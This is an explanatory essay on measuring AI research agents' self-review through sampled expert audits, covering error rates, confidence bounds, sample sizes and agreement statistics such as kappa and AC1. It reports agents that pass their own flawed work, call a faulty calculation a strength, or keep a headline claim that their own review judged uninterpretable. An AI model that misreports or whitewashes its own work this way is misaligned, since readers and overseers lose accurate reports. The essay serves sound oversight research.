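# Sampled expert review as a check on an AI agent's self-assessment

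## What is being checked when experts review a sample of an agent's self-assessments?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a code interpreter and a literature search, until it finishes a task. Scientists now have such agents do whole analyses. The agent picks a method, writes and runs the code, writes up the result, and often grades it. A *self-review* is an assessment of an agent's work by the agent itself, a fresh copy of it, or another model in the same pipeline. It either *passes* the analysis as sound or *flags* it as faulty.

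Sampled expert review checks the agent's verdicts on its own analyses. Human experts judge for themselves whether each analysis in a small sample is sound, and someone then compares their answers with the agent's. The result is often a single percentage, which a reader could take as a grade for the agent's work, a grade for its self-review, or a measure of how often two reviewers agree. These quantities can differ widely for the same agent.

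### Why experts see only a sample

Experts review a sample because reading everything takes too long. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of commercial coding agents a research area, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make progress and not stop. Within a few weeks, on subscriptions costing 800 dollars a month, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes. If one person needs three working days to check each of these 53 items for correctness, novelty and usefulness, checking them all would take about 160 working days, or more than seven months. Gusev and Bernal Neira call this figure rough and suspect it is too low, since three days is short for a careful check of a paper-length draft. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but note that this does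 not establish what fraction of the rest is sound.

Skimming is a poor way to reduce the work of review. Vivek Natarajan, a lead on Google DeepMind's hypothesis-generating agent, warns in the company's essay *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output.

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose auditing the agents' reviewing. Experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, and the auditors publish the error rate and repeat the exercise whenever the models change. Factories do much the same with goods that nobody can inspect one by one. The experts measure how reliable the agents' reviewing is instead of vetting every result before it reaches readers, and everyone else uses the measured rate to decide how far to trust results that no expert has read. Gusev and Bernal Neira would also let a field hand a kind of result over to agent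 review once audits show that agents judge it no worse than people do, and take it back if a later audit shows otherwise.

### Who does the self-review

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI research systems, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) find that agents that turn data into reports mostly grade themselves. They warn that self-critique does not guarantee an independent check. A self-review is less independent the more the reviewer shares with the author, because the reviewer may miss an error for the same reason the author made it.

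An agent's review of its own work is least independent when it takes place in the same session, with all the agent's earlier reasoning still in context. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight pairings of a model with agent software on 100 research tasks, and each run was supposed to end with the agent reviewing its own report. In one run the agent never did the review, and the fields for the report's weakest point and for what would change the agent's mind still held the placeholder "To be filled in". A pipeline that passes every report with no recorded complaint would have passed that one.

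That is one run out of 800, so it doesn't show how often reviews come back empty. Across all the runs, Fei and colleagues report a superficial self-review in 39.9%, a fatal flaw that the review missed in 62.8%, and an error that the review invented in only 0.4%. An AI judge assigned these labels after being calibrated against 50 runs labelled by human experts. Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the labels that require a judgement about the agent's reasoning, so I would treat the percentages as rough estimates. Still, these self-reviews erred overwhelmingly towards leniency, and such a large gap between missed flaws and invented errors is hard to explain away.

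One run looks very much like it shows a blind spot. The agent computed a study's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) with a formula that counted one factor twice, and got 23% where the standard formula gives roughly 8 to 14%. The agent's review then called this calculation the paper's strongest contribution.

A fresh copy of the same model starts without the reasoning of the agent that did the work. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes a particle-physics system built around this idea. Six specialist reviewers check everything from the physics to the bibliography. An arbiter then combines their findings and decides whether to pass the work, send it back for revision, or escalate it to a human or an earlier stage. Each of these agents starts as a new process with no memory.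 The physics reviewer sees only the original request and the work under review, so it reads the analysis roughly as an outside referee would.

The reviews did catch errors. One draft claimed that the data excluded several standard simulation programs "at high significance". The reviewers traced the claim to an over-simplified treatment of correlated uncertainties and forced a revision. But the author, the reviewers and the arbiter all ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Starting fresh removes the author's commitment to a line of argument, but it doesn't correct any errors the model makes about physics or statistics. Some problems did survive the reviews, including figures that Moreno and colleagues call "fully nonsensical". These don't prove a shared blind spot, since in many cases the agents had noticed a problem but not fixed it.

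Gusev and Bernal Neira say that using a different model for the review reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it, because models that learned from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. They had agents running one developer's model check work from another's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did most of the work, though subscription limits pushed most of both the writing and the reviewing onto OpenAI's models. They cite a study in which a panel of nine model judges shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes.

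Human experts are useful as reviewers mainly because they are independent of the agent. They make mistakes too, but they have less reason to make the same ones.

### What counts as a verdict, and what counts as wrong

Before anyone can compare verdicts, somebody has to decide what the self-review's verdict was. This can be unclear when an agent identifies a serious flaw in its review but delivers its conclusion unchanged, which was the most common failure Fei and colleagues found, occurring in 82.5% of runs. In one case, an agent reported that a simple model for forecasting a building's energy load had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable" because the neural network was almost certainly broken, but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

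An agent may note a flaw in its self-review and then deliver the analysis without addressing it. An expert who reads only the review would say it flagged the analysis, while one who looks at what the agent delivered would say it passed. Auditors need to settle how to classify such cases before they start counting. I think the verdict should be the decision that determines what happens to the analysis, because noting a flaw doesn't protect readers if the agent then ignores it.

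In the particle-physics system, a verdict of "revise" sends the work back, and stages typically pass after one or two rounds. An audit of the final verdicts would therefore find mostly passes, with no flags for the errors that reviewers caught along the way.

Reviewers also need to define "wrong" carefully. The agents of Gusev and Bernal Neira at first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark optimisation problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the program checking the certificates had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck. But nobody showed that any of the bounds were false. An expert who checks whether the number is right would therefore grade the discarded bounds differently from one who checks whether the argument holds, and the two would report different error rates for the same agent.

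### A worked example

Suppose an agent has completed 2,000 analyses and given each one final verdict in a self-review, and experts have reviewed all 2,000 without making a mistake.

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |
| **Flagged** | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| **Total** | 210 | 1,790 | 2,000 |

Five rates follow from the table.

- The *true error rate* is the share of all analyses that are wrong: 210 / 2,000 = 10.5%.
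- The *missed-error rate* is the share of passed cases that are wrong: 90 / 1,800 = 5%.
- The *catch rate*, which statisticians also call recall or sensitivity, is the share of all wrong cases that the self-review flags: 120 / 210 = 57%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of all sound cases that the self-review flags: 80 / 1,790 = 4.5%.
- The *agreement rate* is the share of checked cases on which the expert and the self-review give the same verdict. They agree on 1,710 sound cases and 120 wrong ones, so it is 1,830 / 2,000 = 91.5%.

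The missed-error rate of 5% is the risk that an analysis contains an error when someone relies on it because it passed self-review. This rate is easily mistaken for the share of all errors that the self-review misses, which is 43% (90 of 210).

Nobody has the full table, because filling it in at three working days per analysis would take one person 6,000 working days, or more than twenty years. Experts fill in only a few cases, so every rate is an estimate with some sampling error.

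The table also gives a rough idea of how many more errors get through when reviews share blind spots. Suppose a second self-review has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate as the first, and a case is flagged if either review flags it. If the two miss errors independently, both miss a given error with probability 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18%, and about 39 wrong analyses get through instead of 90. If the second review has exactly the same blind spots as the first, all 90 still get through. Real pairs of models presumably fall in between, but we can't tell where from the number of reviewers.

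### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The true error rate measures how good the agent's work is. In the example, about one analysis in ten is wrong, and switching off the self-review would not change that. The rate matters most to someone considering using the agent's output without a filter.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate measure how good the self-review is, because they describe how it handles wrong cases and sound cases. The missed-error rate also depends on how many errors the agent makes. Suppose that a better agent makes a fifth as many errors, 42 in 2,000 analyses, and that the self-review stays the same. The self-review flags 24 of the 42 errors and misses 18, and it also flags about 88 sound cases. The missed-error rate falls from 5% to just under 1% because the agent makes fewer errors, even though the self-review has not improved.

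In the original example, the expert and the self-review agree 91.5% of the time. With the better agent, they agree almost 95% of the time, again without any change in the self-review. Most of the agreement comes from sound analyses that the self-review passed, and a better agent produces more of those. The agreement rate therefore depends on both the quality of the work and the quality of the reviewing. (Statistics such as Cohen's kappa are designed to correct for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance.) Most readers would probably not guess from a 91.5% agreement rate that the self-review lets 43% of the errors through.

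In the audit that Gusev and Bernal Neira propose, experts sample only claims that the agents accepted, which in the example are the 1,800 passed analyses. The audit therefore estimates the missed-error rate, which is the right number to publish for readers who want to build on accepted results. It doesn't determine the other rates, such as the catch rate and the true error rate, because those also depend on how many of the 200 flagged analyses are wrong. With a missed-error rate of 5%, the catch rate would be zero and the true error rate 4.5% if all the flagged analyses were sound. If all of them were wrong, the catch rate would be 69% and the true error rate 14.5%.

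This matters for their more ambitious idea of handing a kind of result over to agents once agents judge it no worse than people do. A missed-error rate of 5% for agents and 8% for human reviewers would not show that agents had met that standard if they had reviewed work with fewer errors to begin with. The comparison requires either that agents and people review the same cases or that catch rates and false-alarm rates are known for both, and a sample of accepted claims cannot supply those rates.

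## How many cases are enough to bound the error rate?

Suppose experts read 30 of the 1,800 analyses that passed the self-review and find all 30 sound. The missed-error rate in the worked example is still 5%, so the experts were lucky. A sample with no errors puts an upper limit on the plausible error rate, and that limit falls as the sample grows, but it can't show that the agent makes no errors.

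Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, finds very little guidance on how much human review to keep when AI models do most of the judging. For a simple random sample, though, the arithmetic is decades old. It assumes that the experts judge every case correctly and that the cases are independent. (Ten analyses of the same faulty dataset tell the experts less than ten unrelated ones, so clustering raises the true ceiling.)

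### A sample with no errors

If a share p of the passed analyses is wrong, one drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the error rate were higher than this bound, the experts would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n for all but the smallest samples. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths or even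 no complications.

| Cases read, all sound | Upper bound on the error rate | Rule of three | Chance of a clean sample if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 36% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 21% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 0.6% |

The formula can also be solved for the number of cases. To rule out an error rate of ε or more with 95% confidence, experts must review ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) cases, rounded up, and find no errors. That is 59 cases for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At three working days per case, one person would need about 177 days to review 59 cases and almost 900 to review 299. The 0.1% target requires more cases than the agent in the example has passed.

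*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) is a good example of how to report a test with no failures. Its system translates plain language into SysML v2, a modelling language for engineers, and all 604 test cases ended with no conformance errors. The paper reports a failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence, and limits this claim to cases drawn from the same mix of four language models. At three days per case, expert review of a sample that size would take more than seven years of work.

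### What a clean sample can hide

The last column of the table shows the opposite risk. When 5% of the passed analyses are wrong, a sample of 30 contains no errors 21% of the time. A team that drew such a sample could truthfully report "no errors found", and a reader might well take the agent to be far better than it is. Reporting the upper bound of 9.5% protects against this, because the true rate of 5% lies well below it.

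Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the same risk for safety tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would complete a 520-prompt benchmark with no failures 59% of the time.

Planning for the minimum number of cases is also risky for the agent's developers. If an auditor accepts the agent only when all 59 cases are sound, an agent with a missed-error rate of 2.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) reports the same 22% for a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%.

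The auditor can allow a few errors by reading more cases. One error in 93 cases still rules out a rate of 5%, as do two in 124 and three in 153. If the auditor allows up to three errors in 153 cases, the agent with the 2.5% rate passes 47% of the time, which is better but still far from certain. The auditor has to pick the rule before the review starts, because adding cases until the agent passes invalidates the 95% guarantee.

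Some statisticians object to using the bound at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an upper bound chosen out of caution can backfire when used in a later calculation. Suppose a conclusion rests on five analyses by five different agents, each with a clean audit of 30 cases. Using the 9.5% bound for every agent gives only a 61% chance that all five analyses are sound. If we instead assume that every error rate was equally likely before the audits, the expected error rate after 30 clean cases is 1/32, or about 3%, and the chance that all five are sound is about 85%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the same objection to the rule of three, because combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism.

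The objection is right that the upper bound is a poor forecast of how many unread analyses are probably wrong. But the bound is useful for checking whether the error rate could still be unacceptably high, which is usually the purpose of an audit. If the auditor publishes the counts ("0 wrong out of 30"), readers can calculate both the forecast and the bound.

### Samples that contain errors

Now suppose the experts read 50 passed analyses and find 3 errors. The observed rate is 6%, and the question is how far the true rate could be from it in either direction. The interval in most textbooks is

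p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate. Statisticians call it the Wald interval. Here it runs from −0.6% to 12.6%, and a negative error rate is impossible.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For 3 errors in 50 cases, its upper end is the error rate at which 3 or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which 3 or more would. The interval runs from 1.3% to 16.5%, so the agent could be excellent or could be getting about one in six passed analyses wrong. An auditor who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the bound to 14.8%. With no errors in the sample, the same one-sided calculation gives the formula behind the rule of three.

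The Wilson interval uses the normal approximation more carefully. For each candidate error rate, it asks whether the observed rate would be surprising, and it uses the spread that the candidate rate implies instead of the spread estimated from the sample. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the formula, where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval:

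(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 errors in 50, this gives 2.1% to 16.2%.

The Wald interval fails near 0% and 100% because it estimates the spread from the observed rate. If the experts find no errors, the estimated spread is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as though the sample had proved that the agent never errs. This happens often when errors are uncommon. With 30 cases and a true error rate of 5%, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 78% of the time, and nearly all the misses come from samples with no errors.

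A larger sample does not always make the interval more reliable. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example with a true rate of 0.5%, the kind of figure that comes up in factory quality control. The interval's coverage (how often it contains the true rate) climbs to 94.5% at 591 cases, then drops to 79.2% at 592. This happens because, when the sample contains one error, the interval just reaches 0.5% at 591 cases but falls just short at 592. Samples with exactly one error are common enough to account for the whole drop.

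People who evaluate AI systems make the same mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average across models with accuracies from 0 to 100%, so it understates the problem for an agent that is nearly always right.

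For 40 cases or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, the Jeffreys interval. They call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" because it guarantees at least 95% coverage and often delivers much more. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for AI evaluations with 15 to 100 cases and also chose Wilson for pass/fail data. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals at these sizes. Bootstrap intervals come from resampling the data, so if all 30 cases in a sample are sound, every resample will also contain only sound cases.

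For setting a ceiling on a low error rate, the exact bound is better than the Wilson bound. After 30 cases with no errors, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 8.3%, while the exact bound is 9.5%. An agent with a true error rate just above 8.3% would produce a clean sample about 7.5% of the time, so the Wilson bound would be too low more often than the 5% allowed. Wilson is fine for estimating a rate with both a lower and an upper limit. The exact bound is a little conservative, but that is acceptable when the audit is meant to guarantee a ceiling.

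Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. The exact bound is still valid for samples that small, but it is too loose to be very useful, since 10 cases with no errors are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

### Choosing a sample size in advance

An auditor may want to estimate a rate to within a chosen margin instead of showing that it lies below a limit. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, gives the usual formula, which comes from turning the Wald interval round:

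n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / δ²,

where p is a guess at the rate and δ is the margin. Take the true error rate in the example, which is about 10% across all 2,000 analyses. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 cases, and to within 10 points only about 35. Halving the margin always quadruples the work, so a margin of 2 points takes about 860 cases.

The formula has the same weaknesses as the Wald interval, but it is accurate enough for planning at an error rate of 10%. If the experts read 138 cases and find 14 errors, the Wilson interval runs from 6.1% to 16.3%, which is about as wide as intended but slightly higher. The auditor should use the formula to choose the sample size and then report a better interval, such as the Wilson interval.

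Sometimes the question is whether the agent meets a standard. Suppose a laboratory will rely on the self-review only if it agrees with experts more than 90% of the time, and its developers believe the real figure is 95%. The auditor has to control two risks: approving a self-review that agrees only 90% of the time, and failing one that agrees 95% of the time. NIST's *Sample sizes required* covers both with

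n = ((z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))².

Here p₀ is 90% and p₁ is 95%. Allowing a 5% chance of the first mistake makes z₁ 1.645, and allowing a 20% chance of the second makes z₂ 0.84. (Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.) The required sample is about 183 cases, and the self-review passes if it agrees with the experts on roughly 172 or more of them. A correction that NIST suggests for the normal approximation adds another 20 cases.

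A sample of 30 cases is too small to reliably distinguish a 90% agreement rate from a 95% one. Experts would agree with the agent's self-review on an average of 27 cases if the true rate is 90%, and 28.5 if it is 95%. Chance variation between samples can easily hide a difference of 1.5 cases.

The figure of 183 also applies only when the 90% standard is fixed. If an auditor instead compares two agents, or the same agent before and after a model update, both rates are uncertain. Telling 95% from 90% then takes about 340 cases for each agent, or 680 in total. Lower error rates require many more cases. Kaur estimates that detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. An agent can therefore meet a fixed standard in an audit far too small to show that it has improved.

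### Why the size of the whole hardly matters

These formulas don't depend on how many analyses the agent has produced. A sample of 50 does bound the error rate more tightly when it comes from 100 analyses than from a million, but the difference is large only when the experts read a substantial share of the total.

With a fixed set of cases, every sound case the experts read leaves fewer sound cases among the rest, so their chance of missing all the errors falls slightly with each draw. If D of N cases are wrong, a random sample of n misses all of them with probability

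(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with D factors in all.

Suppose the experts read 50 cases out of 100 and find them all sound. If five of the 100 were wrong, all five would have to be among the unread 50. The chance of that is 50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96, or 2.8%. With four wrong cases, the chance is 5.9%. So the experts can rule out five or more errors in the whole set at 95% confidence, which lowers the bound on the error rate from the usual 5.8% to 4%.

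If experts sample 50 of the 1,800 passed analyses in the worked example and find no errors, that rules out 104 or more errors among the 1,800. The error rate is then bounded at 5.7%, practically the same as if the number of passed analyses were unlimited.

A rule such as "experts check 10%" therefore gives very different protection depending on batch size. In a batch of 100, a sample of 10 with no errors puts the upper bound at 24 errors, or 24%. In a batch of 2,000, a sample of 200 with no errors puts it at 28, or 1.4%.

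The finite-population correction makes the same adjustment to intervals and planned sample sizes. It multiplies the margin of error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). Reading 50 cases out of 100 makes the margin 29% narrower, while reading 50 out of 1,800 narrows it by only 1.4%. The sample needed for a margin of 5 points falls from 138 cases to about 130 in a set of 2,000, and to 82 in a set of 200.

The corrected bound of 4% is a rate for the whole batch, including the cases already reviewed. If experts review 50 of 100 cases and find no errors, any remaining errors are in the unread half, where four errors would be a rate of 8%. Someone about to rely on an unread analysis should use the 8% figure. The correction also applies only to the current batch. For a claim about what the agent will do next month, the whole batch is a sample of the agent's work, so the bound returns to 5.8%.

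### Rare, severe errors

So far, every error has counted the same. Suppose nine of the 90 errors in the passed analyses are severe because they reverse a paper's main conclusion. A random sample of 100 analyses contains none of the nine about 60% of the time. If the experts find no severe errors in 100 cases, there could still be about 50 among the 1,800.

Ruling out even a single error is almost impossible in practice. If exactly one analysis is wrong, the chance that the sample misses it equals the share of analyses left unread. To be 95% sure that a batch contains no severe errors, experts have to read 95% of it, which in the example means 1,710 analyses and more than 5,000 working days.

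Kaur shows that a clean result quickly loses its value as errors become rarer. If one agent has an error rate of 5% and another 2.5%, the better agent is about 13 times as likely to get through 100 cases without an error. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.05 times as likely, so experts learn almost nothing from 100 clean reviews about which agent they have. For any fixed number of cases, there is an error rate below which even a perfect result can't shift the odds by a factor of two towards an agent with half that rate. With 100 expert reviews, that threshold is about 1.4%.

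Automated testing can measure lower error rates than expert review can, but it still needs many trials. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes 10 million random trials. The failures of the models they tested clustered on a few inputs. One model made 82% of its errors on a word problem about juggling balls when a particular fraction was 2/7. By testing failure-prone inputs more often and then reweighting the results, they cut the number of trials by a factor of up to 156. But they used school mathematics problems, for which software can generate as many variants as needed and check every answer. Even a 156-fold reduction from 10 million trials would leave about 64,000, far too many for experts who need days for each case.

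Kaur concludes that when a harm is this rare, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. A more sensitive test can help if it detects real faults much more reliably and rarely raises false alarms. The same advice applies to expert review, where the limit is a few hundred cases rather than 100,000.

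## What does a high agreement rate show?

The self-review's 91.5% agreement rate in the worked example is high, but only two percentage points higher than if it had passed all 2,000 analyses without reading them. The experts found 1,790 of the analyses sound, so passing every analysis would have produced an agreement rate of 89.5%.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* makes the same point with observers who answer yes or no. Observers B and C each agree with observer A on 80% of subjects, so they look equally good. But C answers "No" every time, and matches A so often only because "No" is A's usual answer.

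### Two kinds of mistake in one number

The experts and the self-review can disagree because the self-review missed an error or because it raised a false alarm. The agreement rate counts these equally, even though a false alarm only leads to a few days of unnecessary checking and a missed error reaches a reader who relies on it.

In the example there are 90 missed errors and 80 false alarms, which makes 170 disagreements. Any other way of splitting the 170 gives the same agreement rate. Suppose a more reluctant self-review looks at the same 2,000 analyses and flags only 40, all of them correctly:

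| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | 170 | 1,790 | 1,960 |
| **Flagged** | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| **Total** | 210 | 1,790 | 2,000 |

Agreement is still 91.5%, but the catch rate has fallen from 57% to 19%, and the missed-error rate has risen from 5% to 8.7%. A stricter self-review could instead flag 380 analyses, including all 210 wrong ones. It would raise 170 false alarms, and its agreement rate would again be 91.5%. So when 210 of 2,000 analyses are wrong and agreement is 91.5%, the catch rate could be anywhere from 19% to 100%.

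The problem gets worse as errors become rarer. The better agent from the first section makes 42 errors in 2,000 analyses, so a rubber stamp, which catches no errors, would agree with the experts 97.9% of the time. The self-review that catches 57% of the errors would agree less often, just under 95% of the time, because its false alarms now outnumber the errors it catches.

### Cohen's kappa

Statisticians have tried to fix this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The most common measure is Cohen's kappa:

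κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate, and pₑ is the rate expected by chance if each rater kept their overall flagging rate but chose which cases to flag independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In the example, the experts find 10.5% of the analyses wrong and the self-review flags 10%. By chance, both would call an analysis wrong 10.5% × 10% = 1.05% of the time and sound 89.5% × 90% = 80.55% of the time. That makes pₑ 81.6%, and kappa is (0.915 − 0.816) / (1 − 0.816), or about 0.54.

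Kappa distinguishes the self-reviews that the agreement rate could not. It is 0.30 for the reluctant self-review, 0.67 for the strict one, and exactly 0 for the rubber stamp.

### The prevalence paradox

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with small tables.

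The first is that kappa can be low when agreement is high. Suppose two raters agree on 85 cases out of 100. If they agree on "yes" in 40 cases and on "no" in 45, kappa is 0.70. If they agree on "yes" in 80 and on "no" in 5, kappa is only 0.32, because raters who say "yes" that often would agree on 78% of cases by chance. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* gives an example with 90% agreement. Kappa is 0.8 when the agreements are divided evenly between the two answers, 0.44 when they are divided 85 to 5, and −0.05 when the raters never agree on a "no".

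Whether this is a fault depends on how the number is used. In the table with a kappa of 0.32, one rater says "no" to 10 cases and the other to 15, but both say "no" to only five of the same cases. If "no" means that an analysis is wrong, the raters mostly disagree about which analyses are wrong, and a low kappa is appropriate.

A more serious problem is that kappa can change even when the reviewing has not. When the better agent replaces the original one, the self-review works exactly as before, yet kappa falls from 0.54 to about 0.29. Comparing kappas between agents, or between fields with different error rates, is therefore unsafe. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that this problem arises when one of the two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases, assuming raters are equally good at recognising both. Almost any agent worth auditing will exceed that threshold, since most of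 its analyses should be sound.

The second paradox is that kappa can rise when the raters differ more in how often they say "yes". Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two tables of 100 cases, each with 60% agreement. In the first, one rater says "yes" to 60 cases and the other to 70, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, the counts are 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26. The larger difference lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa.

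Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each verdict. Agreement on "wrong" is twice the number of cases that both raters call wrong, divided by the two raters' combined number of "wrong" verdicts. Machine-learning researchers know this figure as the F1 score. In the worked example it is 240 / 410, or 59%, while agreement on "sound" is 95%. For the reluctant self-review, the figures are 32% and 95%. Reporting the two figures separately makes it clear that the problem is with the wrong cases.

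### Gwet's AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that the fault lies in kappa's chance term, which treats every verdict as though it could have been luck. Gwet holds that raters usually know the answer and guess only when they don't, so only some of their agreement can be luck.

The resulting coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Gwet assumes that a guess is a coin toss, so a case that involves a guess produces agreement half the time. The share of cases that involve guessing is unknown, and Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts are spread. If raters put half the cases in each category, they may well be guessing a lot. If they put nearly all of them in one category, they can't be tossing coins very often. With p as the share of cases that the two raters flag on average,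 the estimate is 4p(1 − p), and half of that is the chance agreement:

AC1 = (pₒ − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p))

In the example p is 10.25%, halfway between 10.5% and 10%. Chance agreement is then 18.4% instead of kappa's 81.6%, and AC1 is 0.90.

In Gwet's motivating example, two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They agree that 118 people have it and disagree on the other seven, so agreement is 94.4%. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet calls the opposite of what intuition suggests. Gwet's AC1 is 0.94.

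Gwet's intuition is reasonable for two doctors looking for a trait that almost everyone has. But suppose the table came from an audit, and lacking the trait meant that an analysis was wrong. The expert would have found five errors. The self-review would have passed all five and flagged two sound analyses. Its catch rate would be zero, and a coefficient near zero would describe it much better than 0.94.

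Gwet also ran simulations in which 95% of cases had the trait and each rater guessed 5% of the time. On average, kappa was 32 to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it. With 20 cases, AC1's standard deviation from sample to sample was about 0.06, against 0.39 for kappa, so kappa would be too noisy to be much use to an auditor with a small sample.

But the simulated raters either knew the right answer or tossed a coin, as Gwet's theory assumes. Such a rater is wrong equally often on sound and faulty cases. The self-review in the worked example is wrong on 43% of the faulty analyses and 4.5% of the sound ones, so when in doubt it mostly passes the analysis. The self-reviews that Fei and colleagues studied leaned even further towards passing. Lopsided verdicts from reviewers like these may be a sign of leniency, but AC1 is calculated as if they showed knowledge.

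The four self-reviews of the same 2,000 analyses show what follows from this:

| Self-review | Agreement | Catch rate | Missed-error rate | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 57% | 5.0% | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Reluctant (flags 40) | 91.5% | 19% | 8.7% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Strict (flags 380) | 91.5% | 100% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Rubber stamp (flags none) | 89.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0 | 0.88 |

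AC1 is nearly the same for the self-review that catches every error as for the one done without reading anything, and it is slightly higher for the reluctant self-review than for the strict one. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a third coefficient, the B-statistic, because it also stays close to the agreement rate when one verdict dominates. It has the same weakness here, with values of 0.90 for the original self-review, 0.91 for the reluctant one and 0.90 for the rubber stamp.

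Kappa is therefore better than AC1 for testing whether a self-review's verdicts are related to the experts' verdicts on one set of cases. It is a poor way to compare self-reviews of different agents. AC1 varies less from one set of cases to another, but when errors are rare it adds little information beyond the plain agreement rate.

### Verbal scales

Many papers translate these coefficients into words, usually with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists values of zero or below as "poor", up to 0.20 as "slight", up to 0.40 as "fair", up to 0.60 as "moderate", up to 0.80 as "substantial", and anything higher as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary but thought they would be a useful guide.

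Landis and Koch designed the scale for kappa, and it gives odd results with AC1. The self-review in the example has "moderate" agreement with the experts by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. The rubber stamp's AC1 of 0.88 is also "almost perfect". In real data from *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for the same diagnoses. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against comparing AC1 with kappa or using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1.

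### A review of agents' analyses: 70% agreement

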